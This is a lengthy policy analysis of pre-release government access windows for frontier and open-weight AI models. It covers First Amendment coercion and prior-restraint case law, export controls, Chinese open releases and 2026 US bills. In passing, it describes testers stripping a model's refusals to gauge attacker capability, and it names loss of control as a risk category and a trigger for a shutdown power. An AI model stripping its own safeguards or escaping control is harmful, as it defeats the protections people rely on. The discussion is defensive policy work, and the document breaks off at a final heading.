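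The administration says companies cooperate by choice and need nobody's permission, and there is a reasonable case for this. Anthropic was working with government testers long before the export order, and a company that learns its model may help criminals has its own reasons to wait, including the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Cooperation explains much of what OpenAI did, but not what happened on June 12. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after launch. The article adds that the feud between Anthropic and the administration makes it hard to tell whether officials acted for safety or to hurt the company.

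### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have dealt with official requests of this kind for decades, mostly in disputes over speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), the courts allow officials to try to convince a private company, but not to coerce it in order to punish or suppress speech.

The founding case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books, but the commission had no power to ban them. It sent a wholesale distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing "objectionable" publications, thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer usually visited to ask what the firm had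 done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops, even though some of the books were not legally obscene.

The state argued that it was only giving advice. The Court struck down the scheme even though the state had no veto. It agreed that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but found that the firm had not complied voluntarily because, as Justice Brennan wrote, "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats."

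The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to take less interest in certain violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

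To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's authority, what the official said, and how the recipient reacted. An offer of leniency can also support a claim. Some of the insurance policies were illegal, but that didn't protect Vullo, so officials with a genuine security concern could still lose if they used it to suppress speech.

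OpenAI's limited launch would be a mixed case under this test. The two White House offices that made the request had no reported power to stop the model, but neither did Rhode Island's commission. The Commerce Secretary did have that power, and he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive that week. OpenAI changed its plans and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. But nobody has reported an explicit threat, and OpenAI called its compliance voluntary. Purpose would be the hardest element to prove. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group whose opinions she opposed, whereas officials in June were worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computers. Purpose would be much easier to prove if officials ever made a release depend on a model's political answers, as Conner fears.

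### Why the case may never reach a court

A developer under pressure has several reasons not to sue. OpenAI's wait ended after 13 days, and few lawsuits reach a decision that fast. Once officials relent, a judge may dismiss the case as moot unless the developer shows that the same thing is likely to happen again. The developer will also need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. And a lawsuit could force it to hand over test results that a competitor, or lawyers for a hospital that was harmed, would want.

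Winning a lawsuit might not bring much. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a federal appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. The exemption doesn't cover constitutional claims, which is one reason the speech question matters so much.

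AI companies do sue the government when the harm looks lasting. Anthropic sued over the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label, but it is not known to have sued over the export order, which ended after 19 days. A short penalty may therefore influence developers without a court reviewing it.

In *Bantam Books*, the Court observed that a distributor who loses a few titles is unlikely to suffer enough to sue, so it let the publishers, who had more at stake, sue instead. With an AI model, there is usually no separate publisher to sue, because the developer under pressure is also the publisher. According to Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, asked after the June events who outside the laboratories would have standing, the right to bring such a case.

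People waiting to use the model are the obvious candidates to sue, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is an obstacle. In that case, two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had often removed such posts on their own judgment, so the plaintiffs couldn't trace specific removals to the government. They also couldn't show that officials were likely to cause more removals. Before the ruling, The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* had pointed to the lack of likely future harm by contrasting the Murthy plaintiffs with the NRA, whose former insurers were still refusing its business.

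A security researcher denied access to GPT-5.6 in June could have traced the delay to officials more easily than those plaintiffs could, because OpenAI had announced that officials requested it. But by mid-July the researcher would have had the model, and would have needed to prove that officials were about to delay another one. Users have even less evidence when a developer doesn't disclose the reason for a delay.

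### Are model weights speech?

These precedents help an open-weight developer only if publishing weights counts as speech. The Supreme Court has not settled that question, and the closest case arose from the long dispute between cryptographers and the government.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department required him to get an arms export licence. A federal district court ruled for him in 1996. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that source code, the text that programmers write and read, can be protected expression, but it did not extend that conclusion to object code, the version a computer runs. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding. The government later relaxed its rules.

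Weights look more like object code. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but that nobody communicates an idea through billions of individual numbers. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein likewise sees weights mainly as instructions for machines.

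That reasoning can't be the whole answer, because a digital film is also a long string of numbers that only a machine can read, and the First Amendment protects films. A contributor to Lawfare argues that language models are made from expression and produce it, so they have a good claim to be treated as "pure speech" and given the strictest protection. The best reply is that a film file always plays the work its makers chose, while a model may produce sentences that nobody intended. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this point about outputs, though it accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

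Courts might also answer differently for different releases. A university group that publishes weights with a paper about them is doing something close to what Bernstein did, but a company that posts a coding tool is not. Officials also have a better argument for restricting a model because of its hacking ability, which is functional, than because of opinions in its output.

Two analyses from autumn 2026 draw practical conclusions from this uncertainty. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

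Vagle's advice is sensible even for someone who doubts that weights are speech. Officials would lose some speed and secrecy under the protections, but without them, the first judge to rule that weights are speech could strike down the system. Thorlin's warning would give officials a reason to prefer requests to rules, and the government relied on requests with OpenAI. If courts make formal regulation difficult and leave informal pressure almost untouched, officials have an incentive to choose informal pressure, which has fewer safeguards.

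### What a censor must do

A government rule that stops speech before publication is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume that it is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish two forms. A classic prior restraint directly bans publication, and the government can justify it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. An administrative prior restraint requires people to submit material to an agency first, and courts can uphold it if the procedure is fair. Mark and Scher classify limits on open model releases as administrative and expect courts to allow them, provided Congress passes a law that gives an agency the power to impose them.

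Film censorship produced the main rules. In *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a city could require distributors to submit films before showing them. Then Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to Maryland's censors, and a state court convicted him, although the state admitted that it would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It did not forbid advance review, but it required three safeguards:

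- The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, with a fixed limit.
- The court must decide promptly.

If weights were speech and this standard applied, an order like the one against Anthropic would fail every part of it. The company had to satisfy Commerce, there was no time limit, and no judge took part. Under a system that met the standard, a developer would submit its model, and officials would have a set number of days to approve it or ask a court to stop the release. If they did neither, the developer could release the model.

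Courts may require fewer procedural safeguards if a rule doesn't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in city parks without requiring the city to start a lawsuit each time it refused a permit. The city had clear standards and up to 28 days to decide, and applicants could challenge a refusal in court. Courts might treat a threshold for a model's hacking ability the same way, but if the standard is classified, a developer can hardly contest it before a judge.

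### Would a fixed delay be a prior restraint?

Suppose Congress required every developer to give the government a model 30 days before publishing its weights, but gave officials no power to extend the period or forbid release. The law on prior restraints would apply only if weights are speech. If they are, the rule would restrain speech for those 30 days even without a veto, because a developer who published on day 10 would be breaking the law.

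The lack of a veto would help the government defend the review in court but might not be enough. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a village's rule that people needed a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The village issued the permits free and refused almost nobody. The Court objected to making people ask the government first, even as a formality. In 2005, a federal appeals court rejected a 30-day notice requirement for marches in Dearborn, Michigan, partly because it covered small groups that posed little risk to traffic or safety.

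A delay for powerful models would be easier to defend. A march planned in response to the news loses much of its point after 30 days, while a model keeps most of its value. Testers also need time with a model to find out what it can do, whereas the village wanted to know who was speaking. Because nobody can recall published weights, the government could argue that a penalty after publication would come too late to prevent harm.

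Those arguments support a short delay for a narrow class of models. They would be weaker for a rule that covered every open-weight release, including small models well behind the frontier, because most developers would then be waiting for a test that was unlikely to find much. They would be weakest if officials could restart the delay whenever they had further questions, because the developer would again have to wait until officials were satisfied. A court could then reasonably treat the delay as a licence and require the safeguards that Maryland's censors lacked.

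## What can a national window do about models published abroad?

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and neither the US nor the EU can make them wait to publish unless the companies want something from the American or European market. In September 2026, Hedlin gave four examples of leading open-weight models, all Chinese: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

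Kimi K3 came closest to the top of the general rankings. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and within a day of its launch it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for website coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The consultancy AKE reports in *China* (2026) that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But British and American testers found it well behind the newest closed models at hacking, so a general ranking is a poor guide to how much warning defenders need.

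Chinese models are also the base for many models that others publish. According to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. In June the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. A US window would not have covered Alibaba or the Rio government.

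### Reaching a developer through its market

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has the same duties as a French company and faces the same fines if it offers its models there. The US framework is voluntary, and a person familiar with the talks told Axios that "China doesn't care" about staying in Washington's good graces.

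A developer can also give up the European market. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, has published several models under a licence that excludes the EU. If a European company builds one of these models into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's developer, with all the developer's duties. This gives the Commission a company to regulate, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the weights and ignoring the licence. Even a foreign developer that complies fully doesn't have to give European hospitals early access.

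Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said the US framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. He sees the dispute over Chinese models as a separate one about access and government purchasing. US officials have considered several measures of that kind. In 2025 they discussed an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered an advisory against using the models. The Commerce Department weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. In July 2026, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese companies seemed certain to go on that list.

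These measures could reduce the number of American businesses that depend on Chinese models, but they would not give defenders access to a model before its release. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so it would do little by itself to stop Americans from downloading the company's published weights.

### Where export controls still work

Khawam argues that after publication, export controls can work only at "the right chokepoints", and the published files are not among them. The US government accepted this when it first wrote controls on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it left out open-weight models.

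The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, could therefore have exempted some closed American models.

A closed model built on an open one needed an export licence if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. If a company added 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to an open model that had taken 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold would be a quarter of the total, or 3.75 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the company would need a licence. Only removing the original model's refusals would take far too little computation to require a licence. The Commerce Department does not enforce the rule, according to Tech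 Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

| Point of control | What the US can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computing | A licence before a data center serves a Chinese developer | Chips the developer already owns and models it has already trained |
| Unpublished weights held in the US | A licence before anyone sends them abroad | Weights that a foreign company trained itself |
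| American companies that host foreign models | Security checks, or liability for breaches | Anyone who runs the weights on a private machine |
| Published weights | Almost nothing | Every copy |

The government's newest measure acts at the first of these points. Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the rule slows Chinese developers, attackers will wait longer for an open model that matches the best closed ones, and defenders will have more time to prepare. The rule can't affect weights that are already public, and it doesn't give defenders access to the next model before its release.

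### Who bears the cost of a wait

If only American developers have to wait, their foreign competitors gain. *Model Panic*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that the June export order against Anthropic helped Chinese developers whose open models were nearly as capable and much cheaper. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and, according to a commentary in Lawfare, promised businesses access without borders. Z.ai must have prepared the release before the order, so the timing shows that it had a good sales pitch but not how many customers switched.

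The order shut down hosted models, whereas a window would only delay a release. That difference also matters for the industry's objections to a ban on open weights. In the summer, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter opposing one, and OpenAI added its name days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", because copies spread around the world in minutes. The article still supports a ban on models that fail a safety review. Peng's objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a wait of a few weeks.

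Even a few weeks matter at the current pace of releases. GLM-5.2 came out on June 13, and Hedlin had listed its successor by September 24, 103 days later. A 30-day wait would have used up at least 29 percent of GLM-5.2's time as Z.ai's newest model, and a 14-day wait at least 14 percent.

An American developer could also lose its place to a rival while it waited. Suppose a better open model appears at random times, about once every 60 days on average. The chance that at least one appears during a wait of t days is

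1 − e<sup>−t/60</sup>,

which is 39 percent for 30 days and 21 percent for 14. The 60 days are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a leading developer would fight over a difference of two weeks. The loss would be smaller if the rule delayed only the weights, because the developer could sell hosted access in the meantime. Moonshot chose to do that for eleven days with Kimi K3.

Congress could offer developers something in return for the delay, such as a safe harbour, which protects a company from certain penalties if it has followed set rules. Anthropic had cooperated with officials before it launched Fable 5 and still received the June export order. A safe harbour could rule out that kind of surprise for an American open-weight developer. The developer could also tell a bank that federal testers had examined its model, which might win back customers who would otherwise choose a reviewed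 closed model.

The safe harbour would be worth more to a company that sells to banks than to one whose users download the best free model. If it blocked lawsuits as well as government penalties, anyone harmed by the model, such as a hospital, would bear more of the loss.

### Beijing's own limits on open releases

The competition argument depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish freely, which is no longer certain. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described meetings at which Chinese officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. But nine days after the talks were reported, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage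 open-source".

Both positions could fit into one policy. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing was moving toward three levels: free release for basic capabilities, a security review for frontier ones, and domestic use only for the most sensitive models. The review would give the Chinese government an access window. Foreign defenders would gain little from it, and Chinese intelligence agencies might learn early which flaws a new model could find.

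On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through an API, which lets customers use a model on the developer's servers. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling hosted access to foreigners but would need permission to give them the weights.

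China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A strong general-purpose model can do both, so whether its export is prohibited or only restricted would depend largely on how officials classify it. Experts cited in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, stressed that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

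CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues more cautiously that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it could stop them. Events since the draft fit her reading better. GLM-5.3's weights were available to download by October 22, and Alibaba published a small Qwen4 model in early December.

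Several Chinese companies had begun keeping their newest weights private by April, apparently because they could not afford to give away models that were expensive to train, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

On December 3, DeepSeek published safety conditions for its releases. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, explains that the company assigns each model one of three levels for each type of risk, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

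| Level | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's limits |

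Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the safeguards that run on its own servers. These conditions are stricter than those of the US framework, which doesn't cover open models. European law may have influenced DeepSeek's conditions, since the EU's Code of Practice names the same four dangers as DeepSeek does.

But the levels depend on what other companies have published. If another company publishes a model that is better at hacking, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, so one careless competitor can lower DeepSeek's standard. The committee's members come from inside the company, which consults outside experts only when it sees a need. The policy, as reported, also doesn't offer outside defenders early access, though the approval stage for L2 and L3 models would be a good time to give it.

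### Preparing without the developer's help

Defenders can still test a foreign model as soon as it is available. Kimi K3's eleven days of hosted access gave British and American officials time for a first assessment before the weights came out. Security firms could use such a period to search open-source software for flaws, since that code is already public, but they would have more reason to hesitate before sending a hospital's private code to a server in China.

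On release day, testers can run the weights on their own machines, remove the model's refusals and see roughly what an attacker would have. Leaks are no longer a concern, so any number of defenders can take part. But they have no head start, and they can make up for that only by working faster than attackers.

The hardware is one obstacle. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up half a byte, a common form of compression, the model needs

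2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory before it does any work. That takes at least one large AI server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. CAISI or a security firm could reserve such machines in advance and rehearse on the developer's previous model. If testers had already built their tools around GLM-5.2, they could start on GLM-5.3 within hours instead of spending the first days on setup. A hospital would do better to wait for their warnings and patches.

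Publication also gives defenders a tool that nobody can withdraw. When Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its July break-in, it used a compressed version made by Nvidia, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. The two American companies did this without any agreement with Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer.

The other substitute is to prepare with a closed model of similar ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 perform nearly equally well on short hacking tasks, so a security firm that spent four months searching hospital software for flaws with Opus 4.6 could have prepared for GLM-5.2 without hearing from Z.ai. But models with the same score may find different flaws, so the firm would still need to run GLM-5.2 when it came out.

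This kind of preparation depends on closed models staying available. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 48 days before Kimi K3's weights came out, and the US export order took it offline for more than a third of that time. The loss probably mattered little for defense against hacking, because K3 was far enough behind the frontier that defenders could prepare with older closed models instead. If an open model came close to the frontier, defenders would have no older substitute, and a similar order could take away much of their preparation time.

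## How could a window be written so that it does not become a licence?

A developer has good reason to wait for officials' approval if it doesn't know which models they will review, how long they will take or what they might do after a refusal. A law could settle much of that in advance. Congress could, for example, pass a rule with the ten terms below. The rule would apply only to publishing weights, so a developer could still sell hosted access while it waited.

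| Term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A published threshold for hacking ability | Officials choose case by case whom to review |
| A 30-day clock that starts when the developer submits the model | A slow agency holds up a release by never starting |
| Automatic freedom to publish on day 30 | Silence works as a refusal |
| One office that receives every model and speaks for the government | Each agency asks for its own wait |
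| Advice in writing by day 20 | Officials make demands by phone that nobody can check later |
| A ban on using what developers submit for anything but testing and repair | Developers hide problems from the testers |
| Protection from retaliation | An agency punishes a refusal with some other power |
| A court ruling within seven days of a complaint | The pressure ends before a judge can consider it |
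| Quarterly public statistics | A licence develops out of sight |
| Expiry after three years | The rule outlasts the reasons for it |

### Coverage and the clock

If the threshold is secret, developers can't tune a model to score just below it, but they also can't tell whether they have to wait. Examination boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and old papers but not this year's questions. The office could likewise publish the kinds of hacking task it tests, the score that triggers the wait and a set of practice tasks, while keeping the real test tasks secret. A threshold based on training computation would be easier to check, but an efficiently trained model could fall below it and still be good at hacking.

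The rule could also exempt a model that is no better at hacking than models whose weights are already public, since delaying its release would help defenders little.

Officials could keep the 30-day window from starting by calling every submission incomplete. The rule should therefore list what a developer must hand over and give the office two working days to name anything missing. It is harder to decide whether retraining a model should restart the window. If it did, a developer who removed a danger that testers had found would have to wait another 30 days, and some would leave the danger in. If it didn't, testers might get only a few days with the version that people will download. Discouraging fixes seems worse than shortening the tests, so changes made in response to written advice shouldn't restart the window.

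Defenders would start on day 3, using a version of the model hosted by the developer. Their access wouldn't depend on the government, so they could keep working if government testers were furloughed during a funding lapse.

### What officials may say and do

OpenAI had to deal with two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary over GPT-5.6. If a single office ran the window, a developer would know whose answer counts. CAISI has the right skills, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the export order against Anthropic, so an office outside Commerce would be easier to trust.

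The office's letter should separate what the testers found from what they recommend. A developer could ignore the recommendations, but the letter could count against the developer in a later lawsuit, so written advice has some force even without a veto.

Retaliation is hard to prove because an agency can nearly always offer another reason for what it did. US law makes this easier for federal whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Congress could apply that test to any federal action against a developer in the six months after it published weights against written advice. Under such a test, Commerce would have had to show that it would have sent Anthropic the June 12 order even if the company had agreed to withdraw its models that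 afternoon.

The statistics should cover how many models developers submitted, how long each review took, and how many developers published against advice. Developers would also have to report any finished model they held back after they were free to publish it, because such a delay is one sign of de facto licensing.

An expiry date would make Congress look at those figures. The review of cryptography papers in the 1980s was supposed to be a two-year trial, and nobody ended it. But an expiry date can remove a useful law by accident, as the short extensions of the 2015 information-sharing act show. Even after it expires, the rule should let any window already open run to its end and keep protecting what developers have submitted.

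### A grave danger on the last day

Suppose that on day 30 the testers find that the model, with its refusals removed, can take over a type of controller that runs pumps in thousands of water plants. The controller's maker needs ten days to write a fix, but the developer plans to publish the weights the next morning.

If officials can only advise, they warn the developer and the maker, and the developer decides whether to wait. A company with customers and lawyers would probably wait ten days, but one with neither might not.

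A second possibility is to allow one 14-day extension if a named official signs a statement of what the testers found and what somebody would repair in the meantime. In this example the maker would have time to finish the fix, though most plants wouldn't have installed it by the end of the extension. The extension would do almost nothing about a model that could help someone make a virus.

The extension also needs a fixed end date. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but a second waiting period starts only after the companies have supplied that information, and supplying it often takes months.

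Some alarms will be false. Suppose 2 of every 100 submitted models are gravely dangerous, and testers flag 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the others. On average, they would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones, so about 73 percent of their alarms would be false. These rates are invented, but alarms about a rare danger are often wrong even when the test is good. A false alarm would delay a release by two weeks under the extension, but could prevent it altogether under a veto.

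The third answer is a separate emergency power to stop a release, subject to court review. Only this answer can keep a model private when the danger can't be fixed and the developer still wants to publish. But it is a veto, even if it is placed in another section of the law or given to another official. A developer who reads the office's advice on day 20 will know that refusing it could lead the government to block the release.

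In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". Because the agency can order a hold, companies have a strong reason to satisfy its staff, even though they don't need explicit approval to begin.

Congress should judge an emergency power as it would a licence, by asking who decides, on what evidence, and how soon a judge rules. Developers could still face a veto without this power, because Commerce has already used export law as one, and that law can cover unpublished weights held in the United States. A carefully limited emergency power could leave developers freer than they are now if it replaced the existing powers rather than adding to them.

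### What the 2026 proposals would do

Only one of the main American proposals of 2026 would create a mandatory access window. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure and the makers of their software could try the model against their systems in a secure test facility before its release.

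The NSA could respond only with guidance for "voluntary vendor actions". In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the law firm King & Spalding calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime."

The bill's penalty clause is less reassuring. A developer that skipped the 21 days would owe at least $100,000 for every day its model was available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", and the bill sets no deadline for that guidance. Under a literal reading, the developer could give the NSA its model and still be fined until the guidance arrived. It could avoid the case by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a notice, but nobody can withdraw published weights. A court might read the clause more leniently, because it counts only models that the developer "controlled". Congress could remove the doubt by ending the fine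 21 days after the NSA receives the model.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no window. A developer would have to publish its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a release, so it could post the report and the weights at the same time. The bill does treat publishing weights as changing the danger. It lists this as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that had previously only hosted a model would have to publish a second report.

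The same bill would bar states from requiring developers to provide access to their models for assessments of catastrophic risk. If it passed as written, there would be no mandatory federal window, and the states could hardly create their own. Rep. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that this clause targets state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

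Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a present or impending danger that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it any number of times with new findings.

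Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on March 1 and asks for a hearing the next day. The Secretary has until April 1 to decide and must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary also judges whether it does. The order lapses by April 8 unless a final order has replaced it. Until there is a final order, a court can suspend the provisional one only on a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. The developer could therefore wait more than five weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The court would then have to move quickly, but it could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If weights are speech, this falls well short of the film-censorship standard, under which the censor has to go to court.

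The FRONTIER Act would also improve on present law by making section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. However, officials could still use another law if they gave another reason, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter in June gave no reason at all. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that under the bill the government could see a lot but "only act on large events". This narrowness protects developers, but it also means that a model able to shut down one rural hospital might never qualify for restriction under section 8.

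Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models already in use. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a costly hosted system would have to keep the ability to shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a loss of control. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would count as refused if the department didn't answer in five days. A window needs the opposite default, so that a developer can publish if the government doesn't answer, though refusal by default is easier to defend once harm has occurred. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside the bill.

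The Senate draft is known only from news reports. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described talks on a law that would make developers responsible for designing safe products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the government could block the release of some of the most advanced models, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A power to block is milder than a licence, because a developer may release its model unless the government acts. But if the Secretary could demand proof and block the model until the proof was satisfactory, the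 power would work much like a licence.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes a bargain instead of a duty in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The leading laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against threats such as model theft. They would get it if they committed to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Defenders would know well ahead when to expect new weights, and developers would have a legal reason to resist an official who asked them to wait. But a slow evaluator could delay a release as much as a slow agency could, so the bargain would need a deadline for evaluators too.

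| Proposal | What the government gets before release | Power to block a release | Open weights | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | The model and its weights, for 21 days | None, but heavy fines for skipping the window | No separate rule or exemption in the testing provisions | Introduced in summer 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | At most a report, which may come on release day | Emergency orders | Publishing weights can trigger a new report | Introduced July 23 and sent to two committees |
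| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Nothing | None before release; shutdown orders after an incident | Largely outside it | Introduced July 23 |
| Senate draft | Possibly proof of reasonable steps | Yes, with a challenge in court | Not reported | Talks stalled in September |
| Manhattan Institute's proposal | Nothing specified; independent evaluators assess the model | A failed evaluation removes the commitment to publish | Its main subject | Published October 23; not a bill |

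None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action after its referral to committee, and PolicyRisk's page on the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed that bill only as introduced. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

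### Three developers under the specimen rule

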